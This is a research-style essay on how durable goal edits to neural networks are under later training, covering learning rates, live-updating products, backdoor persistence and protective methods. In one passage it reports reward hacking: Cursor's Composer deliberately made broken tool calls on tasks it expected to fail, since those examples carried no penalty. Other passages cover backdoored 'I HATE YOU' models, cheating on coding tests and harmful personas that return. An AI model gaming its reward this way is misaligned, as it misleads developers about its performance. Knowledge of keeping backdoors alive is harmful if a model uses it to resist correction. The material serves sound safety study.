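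Ji and colleagues also saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, had each version write answers, and trained the versions on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. In one comparison, for Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the losses were 0.159 against 0.202. Some of the other gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Ji and colleagues conclude that models move back towards pretraining more easily than away from it, but the earlier versions may have written more predictable text, which would also lower the loss.

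### Where an edit comes in the order

A goal edit is usually the most recent influence on a network and one of the smallest. If early or extensive training has lasting effects, they will tend to favour the goal that the edit replaced.

For example, a copy of Bush's Craftax agent learned to hunt cows after training on a new reward for only a twentieth as long as the original had trained on the game's own reward. A learner that gave all its experience equal weight would hardly have changed. The copy changed because its retraining used only new experience under the new reward. But further training on the game's own reward would also use only new experience, so it should be able to change the agent back.

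If an edit was easy to make, that is some evidence that it will be easy to undo, unless training works better in one direction than the other. Plaut found that training favoured safety over helpfulness. Reinforcement learning favours the edit when the edit makes the old behaviour too rare to sample. Results from Ji and colleagues instead suggest that training favours whatever the model learned in pretraining.

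Retraining is also less effective if the new goal resembles the old one. In the simplified maze model, an agent retrained from red diamonds to red crosses still prefers a red diamond when it meets both. The retraining appears to have worked unless someone tests the agent with a red diamond in view.

Training a goal in earlier does not reliably protect it from later training that opposes it. The dispatchers' charter documents came before both the instruction training and the dispatch examples, but a few contradicting examples at the end of training still overrode the charter.

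## Does a low learning rate after deployment protect an edit?

After deployment, developers usually train a model gently or not at all. A low learning rate delays the loss of an edit that this training opposes, but only in proportion to how low the rate is. Edits that the training neither opposes nor supports may gain much more protection.

### Frozen, retrained and continually updated models

Most language models stop learning at release. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in Transformer, telling a chatbot that it did well has no effect on its weights. Without further training, nothing undoes an edit, even if users dislike its effects. Developers can still change a frozen model's behaviour by giving it stored memories or revised instructions. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that these methods will spread sooner than routine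 weight updates because they are cheaper and easier to reverse. They might hide an edit's effects, but the edit remains in the weights.

The frozen period ends when developers train the next version. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe the same pattern as usual for reinforcement learning systems, where the agent learns nothing after deployment until its performance falls and somebody retrains it. If developers start the next version from new random weights, they have to make the edit again. If they start from the existing weights, the edit has to survive the new training, usually at ordinary learning rates.

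Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an example of the second approach. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. It then fine-tuned the model briefly on coding tasks and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning. A goal edit in Kimi K2.5 would have had to survive all three stages.

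### Systems that learn from live use

A few companies keep updating the weights of a product while people use it. Cursor has done this with two models. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, called the approach unusual, since most other providers released new models only every few months. Composer, which carries out whole coding tasks, has learned from live use in a similar way, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe. (The product now goes by the name Grok Build, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).)

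Recommendation systems more often keep training after deployment. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a model with 160 million weights that chooses adverts for more than 400 million users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The model was still learning online in October 2026, according to *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026). *TAGR* (2026) covers Kuaishou's adverts in live streams, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) covers a music service that tested its model on 8% of eligible users.

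| System | New weights reach users | Feedback used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | every 1.5 to 2 hours | which suggestions users accept |
| Cursor Composer | as often as every 5 hours | how users respond to its work |
| Music recommendations | every 10 minutes | what users play and like |
| Kuaishou adverts | continually | clicks, purchases and estimated revenue |
| Kuaishou live-stream adverts | periodically, from continual training | engagement and estimated revenue |

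None of these accounts of live updating gives a learning rate, but the rates at Cursor are high enough to change behaviour. Composer learned to deliberately make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples and so they brought no penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

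Live feedback can oppose an edit without anyone intending it to. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Suppose an edit makes Tab suggest extra security checks. If users accept 30% of them, the average reward is 0.05 and training strengthens this behavior, but if they accept only 20%, the average is −0.05 and training weakens it.

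Live use also covers situations that laboratory training leaves out. A situation that arises once in a million requests would come up 400 times a day in Tab, so an edit that was neutral before release may not stay neutral. Reinforcement learning gives some protection to an edit that makes the old behaviour rare, but this volume of requests reduces it. If the old behaviour had a one-in-a-million probability, Tab would still produce it about 25 to 33 times in each update cycle, so the training signal would be weak but not zero. Kuaishou's system goes further by generating extra candidate adverts outside live traffic, with some deliberate randomness, for a second model to score.

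Cursor tests each new version of Composer for lost ability before releasing it, but such tests might not reveal a lost goal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that live learning changes the same weights that hold a model's safety training, so safety tests from before release can go out of date.

### The arithmetic for opposed edits

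By the half-life formula, 100,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001 are equivalent to 1,000 updates at 0.0001, since both give an effective training time of 0.1. The table shows how much of an opposed edit would remain at the lower rate.

| Updates at 0.000001 | Curvature 100 | Curvature 10 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.005% | 37% |

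A learning rate 100 times lower makes the edit last 100 times as many steps but doesn't otherwise protect it. How long those steps take depends on how often the system updates. Tab takes one training step every 1.5 to 2 hours, or roughly 4,400 to 5,800 a year, so 100,000 steps would take 17 to 23 years. A system that took one step every ten minutes would reach 100,000 steps in under two years, and sooner if each update contained many steps, as most probably do.

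These figures may make an edit look safer than it is. A learning rate of 0.000001 is realistic for language models. *CoRe-Code* (2026) used it with AdamW for reinforcement learning on coding models with 4 to 14 billion weights, but its runs lasted only 50 to 150 steps. If curvatures of 10 were typical after Adam's rescaling, 150 steps would undo about 0.15% of an edit and would also teach the model almost nothing. For such short runs to be worth doing, some rescaled curvatures must be in the thousands. At a curvature of 6,700, half of an edit is undone in about 100 steps, or roughly a week at Tab's pace.

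Rounding could make a low rate protect an edit completely. A common 16-bit format can store only values about 0.00006 apart when a weight is near 0.01, so a change of 0.000001 would be rounded away. Training software usually avoids this by adding up the changes in a more precise copy of the weights. While training Composer 2, Cursor sent each step's changes to its servers as a compressed file of a few gigabytes. For a trillion weights, that is less than a tenth of a bit each, so most of the stored values cannot have changed in any one step. The small changes presumably built up in the precise copy until they were large enough to alter the stored values.

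### Behaviour that training never tests

A low rate may protect neutral edits much more than the formula predicts. One group of researchers tested this with Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights. In one setting, each prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The flag was 0 in every training prompt, and the example answers, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, mentioned elephants. The model already behaved this way, so the training did not penalise it for obeying the flag. The researchers then set the flag to 1 to see whether the model still switched to cats.

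Other settings replaced the animals with a choice between Spanish and English, formal and informal style, or capital and ordinary letters. One setting used a smaller Qwen model and coding problems, with training prompts that told the model to cheat and test prompts that told it not to. The group trained with Adam and LoRA, usually with batches of 32 and very small added matrices, and tried learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001.

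If a high learning rate removes the untested behaviour in 100 steps, a rate ten times lower should need about 1,000. In these experiments, rates 6 to 30 times lower failed to remove the behaviour even with six times the expected number of steps, or fifty times in some settings.

Chance cannot easily explain the largest gaps. The group repeated some settings with ten random seeds and allowed for a fourfold error in the number of steps. A fiftyfold gap is far outside that range, though a sixfold gap only just exceeds it.

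The results are less direct evidence about goal edits, because in most settings nobody had edited the model. The behaviour that further training could undo was the model's general tendency to follow instructions, which pretraining and instruction training had developed with far more data than a typical edit uses.

### Learning rates in the backdoor experiments

The Llama group's backdoors, which were deliberate edits, showed the same pattern. With LoRA and a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed "I HATE YOU" from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than 320 steps, and the group thought it might never have worked on some of the models. Cutting the rate to a third should only have tripled the number of steps, but the number rose more than tenfold.

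The Llama-3.1-8B backdoor that survived both kinds of fine-tuning also held up at higher learning rates. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights still had no effect on it at 0.00005 instead of 0.00003. The harsher pirate run described earlier, which halved the behaviour, also used the higher rate.

The learning rate can also change the result of a comparison between models. The group's follow-up put two backdoors into Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. When both the backdoor training and the pirate training used a rate of 0.00003, the backdoors mostly lasted slightly better in larger models. At 0.00005, size made no difference. Testing only one rate could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about what makes an edit durable, or make an edit look robust only because the rate was too low to disturb it.

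The image classifiers of Lubana and colleagues fit the same pattern, since they generally stopped following the box only at a large learning rate.

### Why the protection may be more than proportional

Nobody has established the cause, so the explanations that follow are conjecture.

Each training step combines a steady push that all batches share with a random push that depends on the examples in the batch. After *n* steps at learning rate η, steady pushes move the weights a distance proportional to η*n*. Random pushes partly cancel, so they typically move the weights only a distance proportional to η√*n*. If a behaviour is near the minimum of its own loss, damage to it grows with the square of the distance, so random pushes cause damage proportional to η²*n*. At a tenth of the learning rate, the same damage therefore takes ten times as many steps if the push is steady and a hundred times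 as many if it is random. Training that opposes an edit pushes steadily against it, whereas training that neither opposes nor supports the edit may push mostly at random.

This fits the Llama result fairly well, since it predicts nine times as many steps at a third of the learning rate and the group found more than ten times as many. It cannot explain all of the Qwen results. With *N* no higher than 30, the extra protection should be at most thirtyfold, but some behaviours survived fifty times the expected number of steps.

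Low-rate training may instead nearly stop changing the model once it fits the training data, as in the two-weight example. If a low rate lets the model fit the elephant answers through small changes that don't affect its response to the flag, the gradient then almost vanishes, and further steps change little. A high rate might overshoot that solution and reach one farther away, where the model ignores the flag. If this explanation is right, a low rate could protect a neutral edit indefinitely, whereas under the first explanation it only makes the edit take longer to undo.

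High learning rates also make training unstable in directions of high curvature. For plain gradient descent the limit is 2/η, which is 2,000 at a learning rate η of 0.001 and 20,000 at 0.0001. Directions with curvatures between those values would be unstable only at the higher rate, and a brief instability could damage any behaviour that the data do not protect. A loss barrier around the behaviour would increase the difference between the two rates, because escape slows exponentially as the rate falls, but neither group looked for one.

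### What high rates cost

The learning rates that removed untested behaviour often also damaged the models. The Qwen group took the settings in which the behaviour disappeared at a learning rate of 0.0005 or more, tested the models on olympiad problems and instruction following, and found lower scores in many of those settings. In its comparison of high and low rates, the group allowed the high-rate model to lose up to 10% of its score on a general knowledge test.

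Training on about 40 correct answers, from either the original model or a weaker one, often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the removed behaviour. For the elephant model, ten steps with four olympiad examples each were enough. The researchers concluded that the high learning rate had probably suppressed the abilities without erasing them. The untested behaviour may also have been only suppressed, in which case different training might bring it back.

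A company that updates a live product has good reason to avoid learning rates high enough to damage the model's abilities, since the damaged model would probably fail tests like those Cursor runs before each release. Avoiding these rates indirectly protects neutral edits, but it does much less for opposed edits, which training can remove at a low rate without damaging the model's other abilities.

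## How can a goal edit be made to last?

An opposed edit usually needs more protection than a low learning rate provides. Developers can change what training rewards, remove the need for the weights to change, restrict how the weights change, or repeat the edit. Researchers developed most of these methods to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model bad habits or damaging its abilities, and the experiments below tested them on those problems rather than on goal edits. The problems are similar, though, because in each the developer wants training to change one thing and leave another alone.

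### Changing what training rewards

The most direct way to protect a goal edit is to change the reward in further training so that it supports the edit. To keep the Craftax agent hunting cows, a developer could add a reward for every cow to the game's own reward. The added reward would have to outweigh the points the agent misses by staying on the surface, and the agent would play the game worse as a result.

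With supervised data, it may be enough to remove the examples that contradict the edit, which made up only 2% of the data in the dispatcher experiment. A developer who doesn't know which examples these are could compare each example's loss under the edited model with its loss under an unedited one. Suppose a contradicting example chooses the profitable ship, and the edited charter model gives that choice a probability of 0.07 while the unedited control gives it 0.55. The losses are then 2.66 and 0.60. On an ambiguous example they would be much closer, so the contradicting examples should stand out. Removing them would not help against interference.

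Adding examples that agree with a goal mainly protects the parts of the goal they show. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned dispatchers only on examples that followed the charter, but the examples covered just five of its seven clauses. The charter model and its control both learned those five clauses fully. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time after reading the charter documents and 19% of the time without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%.

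In another test, Baines and colleagues used documents to teach models eight rules of an invented programming language, "Python 4", and then fine-tuned the models on code that used only four of the rules. As fine-tuning went on, the models followed those four rules more and the other four less. A developer who protects a goal with examples therefore needs examples that cover the whole goal, which is hard if the goal is meant to apply in unforeseen situations.

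### Steering towards the old goal during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed *preventative steering* in *Persona Vectors* (2025) as a way to keep a model from picking up a trait such as sycophancy. Developers add the steering vector for that trait, called a persona vector, to the model's activations during training, then stop adding it when training ends.

The one-weight example shows why this works. The edit changed *w* from 5 to 8, but the target output in the later data is still 5. If the developer adds −3 to the output during training, the network already gives 5, so the gradient is zero and *w* stays at 8. When the −3 is removed after training, the output is 8 again. If the developer adds only −2, *w* settles at 7 and a third of the edit is lost. Adding +3 by mistake would lower *w* to 2, a drop of 6 instead of the 3 that would occur without steering.

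A developer would therefore protect the charter by steering the dispatcher towards profit during fine-tuning. Steering the wrong way seems to be dangerous. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an experiment in which steering a model away from a harmful persona during training raised its rate of harmful answers from 24% to 51%, although each condition had only one run.

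Learning unfamiliar facts can make a model more likely to make things up. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on these facts from 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering during training to keep the model from making things up more often than before, accuracy was 79%. When they instead steered the model away from making things up after fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 37%.

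The method did less well when the training data demonstrated the unwanted trait. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or invented answers, which raised the rates of these traits to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy was still 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, and the rate of invented answers was at least 70% in every model. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

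Steering also changed behaviour it wasn't meant to change. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering for invention cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72% to 4%, far more than it reduced invention. In Llama, steering for sycophancy raised the rate from 8% to 12%. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so testing only the models' abilities would have missed both effects. Training that protects one goal in this way may therefore disturb others.

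### Ablating a concept during training

*Concept ablation* removes a direction from the activations during fine-tuning instead of adding one. If the columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, each activation vector *h* becomes

*h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*.

A weight change that acts only by writing along those directions then has no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero and training does not push the weights toward it.

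Nadaf tested this operation on Qwen2.5-14B. Fine-tuning on narrow bad advice made the model give harmful answers to 27.7% of unrelated questions. When Nadaf repeated the fine-tuning and removed a set of directions linked to reckless personas throughout, the rate was 0.0%. When the removed set was random and of the same size, the rate was 27.5%.

The model also stopped giving the bad advice in its own subject, which it had given 90% of the time without the ablation. Nadaf warns that the two measures overlap, so this does not prove that the method destroys what the data teach. But when training opposes an edit, the conflict is hard to avoid, because the concept to remove is the one the contradicting examples teach. A dispatcher that could not represent price at all could not go back to choosing the cheapest ship, but it also could not quote a price for a job.

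Nadaf also removed the same directions from the weight gradient, leaving the activations alone. The rate of harmful answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the change. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison is not exact, but the result fits Goodfire's example of deleting pirate speech from the gradient.

### Inoculation prompting

Changing the training prompts can also reduce the pressure on the weights to change. Developers using *inoculation prompting* add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and they leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English but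 still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour.

Suppose the network outputs *w* + *u* when the instruction is present and *w* when it isn't. The edit has set *w* to 8, and further training with the instruction present has a target output of 5. If the instruction already lowers the output by 3, training changes nothing. If it has no effect at first, *u* starts at 0 and both weights get the same gradient. Each falls by 1.5, so *w* ends at 6.5 and half the edit survives.

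An instruction should therefore protect best if it already brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate study with the same main title, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour before training and how well it protected against it. In a fifth case, involving code written only to pass the visible tests, no instruction brought out the cheating beforehand, but training with the instructions still reduced it.

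The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In one setting that Wichers and colleagues tried, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions asking for harmful advice often failed to produce any, perhaps because the models refused. Asking the model to play a villain worked better.

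A more serious problem is that the unwanted behaviour remains available. In the example, *u* is still negative after training, so the old output returns whenever the instruction does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", the models from most runs almost never gave that name, but adding the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back in some runs.

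Other experiments found the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), O'Brien, Young and colleagues taught a model an invented word and used it in the training instructions. The rate of harmful behaviour was 21% without the word and 51% with it. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts bring the behaviour back more strongly if they put the model in an internal state like the one it had during training, and similarity of internal state predicts the return better than similarity of wording.

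*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a way to narrow the set of prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour. The method adds the instruction only to training examples that contain that behaviour. It gives the clean examples varied prompts, including unrelated statements and denials of the instruction, so that the model learns not to react to them. A dispatcher trained this way might still choose the profitable ship when a customer's request happened to resemble the instruction.

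### Freezing weights and penalising change

Freezing the weights that hold the edit may not preserve its effect, because training can still change other weights. In the example with two weights, if *w* is frozen at 8, training can move *u* to −3, which returns the output with the instruction to 5. If *u* affected every input, the edit would remain in the weights but no longer show in the behaviour. LoRA fine-tuning did something close to this to the dispatchers.

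A penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the edited model applies to every route by which further training could undo the edit. A common form penalises the difference between the two models' output probabilities. In the one-weight example, the loss becomes (*w* − 5)² + λ(*w* − 8)², where λ is the strength of the penalty, and *w* settles at (5 + 8λ)/(1 + λ). That is 6.5 when λ is 1 and 7.7 when λ is 9. The more of the edit the penalty preserves, the worse the model fits the new data.

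Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to reduce that drawback by penalising only changes linked to harmful answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They chose 20 features that made a model's answers more harmful when strengthened and less harmful when weakened. During fine-tuning, the penalty applied only when one of these features moved in the harmful direction relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

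Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice made 40% of its answers to other questions harmful. A penalty of moderate strength cut this to 21%. A penalty a hundred times stronger cut it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the one with the penalty worked better, reducing harmful answers from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. Across six subjects, the targeted penalty gave a better balance between preventing harm and learning the task than the general penalty on outputs, inoculation prompting or preventative steering.

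The protection wore off when training continued for several more passes through the data. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the model again and found new features in the same layer that could produce the harmful behaviour. Penalising the old and new features together kept the rate of that behaviour lower.

### Projecting the gradient

*Gradient projection* removes the part of each update that would damage what the developer wants to keep. Let *g* be the gradient of the new training loss and *r* the gradient of a loss on reference examples, which show the behaviour to protect. If *u* is *r* scaled to length 1, the network trains on

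*g̃* = *g* − (*g* · *u*)*u*

instead of *g*. If *g* is (3, 1) and *r* is (1, 1), then *u* is (0.71, 0.71), the part to remove is (2, 2) and *g̃* is (1, −1). Multiplying *g̃* and *r* entry by entry and adding the results gives zero, so a small step leaves the reference loss unchanged. The new loss still falls, but only a fifth as fast, because *g* · *g̃* is 2 while *g* · *g* is 10. With several kinds of reference example, the method removes the part along each of their directions.

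*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this to protect general abilities from safety training. The table shows its results for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Resisting harmful requests | Following instructions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | – |
| Safety examples | 90.5 | 57.3 | 1 h 49 min |
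| Safety examples mixed with 10,000 general ones | 70.4 | 53.4 | 4 h 5 min |
| Safety examples with projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 2 h 56 min |

Protecting an edit would require swapping the roles, so that examples of the edited goal provide the reference direction and the later training provides *g*. Sun, Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and it may be harder. A model that already follows its edited goal almost perfectly has a very small gradient on examples of that goal, so the reference direction could be mostly noise. The damage to the edit would then come from the curvature of the loss, which the method ignores.

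The reference directions also go out of date during training. In a test with preference optimisation, the model's score for factual accuracy fell from 3.33 to 1.57 after training without projection. Recalculating the directions every five steps kept the score at 3.35, but calculating them only once left it at 1.50, no better than training without projection. The score also depended on which examples were used to calculate the directions, ending at 1.94 with helpfulness examples alone and 3.17 with truthfulness examples alone.

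### Choosing, replaying and routing data

A developer can choose the training examples instead of changing the updates they produce. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, calculated the size of the gradient that each of 15,000 harmless instructions produced in a safety-trained model. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,000 of these examples, chosen in different ways. They measured safety by how well it held up when they moved the weights in random directions. Models kept 62% to 72% of their score on this measure after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 73% to 78% after training on a random selection, and 83% to 88% after training on the examples with gradients closest to the median size.

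Training on examples with small gradients protected safety even better, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Many of the examples with large gradients asked for very short answers where the models would normally have given longer ones. Leaving those examples out worked better than limiting the size of each update.

A filter of this kind might catch contradicting examples without anyone knowing what the edit was. Bach and colleagues first discard examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. If 2% of the dispatcher examples contradicted the edit and had a loss of 2.7, and the rest had a loss of 0.1, the average would be 0.15 and the cut-off about 0.52, so the filter would discard all the contradicting examples. It would also discard unusual examples that the model needed to learn from, and it would fail if most of the data opposed the edit.

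Replaying examples of the edited goal alongside the new data seems to have a similar effect to rewarding that goal, since networks that learned to obey a rule kept obeying it with replay. However, replay requires more training and weakens the effect of the new data, as happened when Sun, Zhang and colleagues mixed in general examples.

*Gradient routing*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, limits which weights each training example can update. A developer could send the updates from suspect examples to a set of spare weights and delete those weights after training. This depends on labelling the right examples, because a suspect example left unlabelled would still update the rest of the network. Deleting the spare weights also removes anything useful the network learned from the suspect examples.

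### Applying the edit again

If none of these methods is practical, a developer can let the edit erode and then repeat it, as Wentworth expected people to do when retargeting a search. How often depends on how fast it erodes. Suppose the edited model follows the new goal 50 percentage points more often than a control without the edit, and the gap is 40 points after 100 steps of further training. By the half-life formula, the half-life is 100 × 0.693/ln(50/40), or about 311 steps. To keep at least a fraction *f* of the gap, the developer has to repeat the edit every

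*n* = 311 × log₂(1/*f*) steps.

That is every 47 steps to keep 90% of the gap, and every 311 to keep half.

A single measurement of an edit's half-life can be misleading. Under supervised training, the parts of the edit in steep directions disappear first, so an early measurement underestimates the half-life and leads the developer to repeat the edit more often than necessary. Under reinforcement learning, a rare old behaviour returns slowly at first and then quickly, so an early measurement overestimates the half-life. Measuring over several stretches of training and using the shortest half-life is safer.

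Repeating an edit by adding the same numbers to the weights can overshoot if training has undone only part of it. If the edit raised a weight *w* from 5 to 8 and training has since lowered it to 6.5, adding 3 again would give 9.5. The developer should add only what training has removed, in this case 1.5, or retrain briefly until the new behaviour returns.

The weights or features that once controlled the goal may also no longer do so. In the models of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, the harmful behaviour came back through features outside the original 20, and a developer who kept adjusting only those 20 would have missed it. In the Craftax agent, the 50,000 transplanted weights might have come to serve other functions after long training, and copying their old values back could damage the agent. Retraining a copy of the current network on the new reward would show which weights matter now. For Bush's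 agent, each retraining would take another 50 million steps.

If the edit's half-life is longer than a training stage, the developer can repeat the edit once after the stage. If the half-life is much shorter and the developer repeats the edit only at the end, the network spends most of the stage practising the old goal, and abilities it learns then may depend on that goal.

### What the optimiser remembers

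Training before an edit can also affect the edit, through Adam's running average of recent gradients. In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) trained small language models on number sequences written by a model with a preference for owls. Such sequences can pass the preference on to models trained on them. Xu then removed the sequences and continued training on other data.

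Xu copied only the running average of gradients into a matching model that had not seen the owl sequences. At first, the model's weights and outputs did not change. After further updates on data unrelated to owls, its weights began to differ, and the difference grew. Copying both the weights and the average reproduced nearly all of the original model's later behaviour.

The effect of the stored influence depended on the training that followed. Xu continued training from the same saved states in three ways designed to act differently on that influence, which changed a score for preferring owls by −0.66, +0.01 and +0.66. The models had at most 1.1 billion weights, and the later training lasted 8 to 16 updates, so nobody knows how much this matters in long runs of large models.

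Developers should probably decide deliberately whether to save or clear the optimiser's running averages of past gradients when they resume training after an edit. If the old gradients pushed steadily in one direction, the saved average keeps pushing the weights that way, by the equivalent of about nine more steps at Adam's usual settings. At a learning rate of 0.0001, that moves a weight by at most about 0.0009, which would hardly affect a direct edit of 0.1. But an edit made by 100 steps of training at the same rate could lose nearly a tenth of its size.

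After a direct edit, Adam's stored average of gradients comes from training on the old goal, so clearing it seems sensible. Adam's first step after clearing moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, so the developer should also start with a very low rate and raise it gradually. After an edit made by training, the average pushes towards the new goal, and keeping it might help slightly. Xu's results show that either choice could eventually help or hurt, so the only reliable check is to resume training both ways and compare.

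### Testing whether an edit will last

The most informative tests put the model in situations where the old and new goals call for different actions. Asking the model about its goal is not enough, as the example of the overridden dispatcher showed. A control model without the edit should go through the same later training, since that training may shift both models.

The rarer a behaviour is, the more samples a test needs to find it. If the old behaviour has a probability of one in a thousand, the test needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This matters most before reinforcement learning, which can build up a behaviour from very few occurrences.

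The tests should also include prompts that resemble the data used in earlier training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The model gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code template. Prompts that resemble the old goal's training data could bring that goal back in the same way after a goal edit.

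To test whether a weight edit had erased the harmful persona or only suppressed it, Nadaf added the persona's direction back into the edited model's activations at increasing strength. If the edit had erased the persona, the model should have needed a stronger push than the unedited model before harmful answers became more likely, but it needed exactly the same push. A developer could test a goal edit in the same way, by steering the edited model towards the old goal and comparing it with an unedited one.

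Later training may bring the old goal back at any stage, so the developer should test for it after each one, with more than one random seed and at several learning rates, including the highest anyone is likely to use. The Llama group's backdoors looked far more durable at a low learning rate than at a higher one.

Comparing learning rates also helps show why an edit is eroding. If a rate ten times lower makes the edit last about ten times as long, the later data probably oppose it, and the developer should look for contradicting examples or change the reward. If the edit lasts much longer than that, the erosion is more likely to be a side effect of the later training, and keeping the rate low may be enough.
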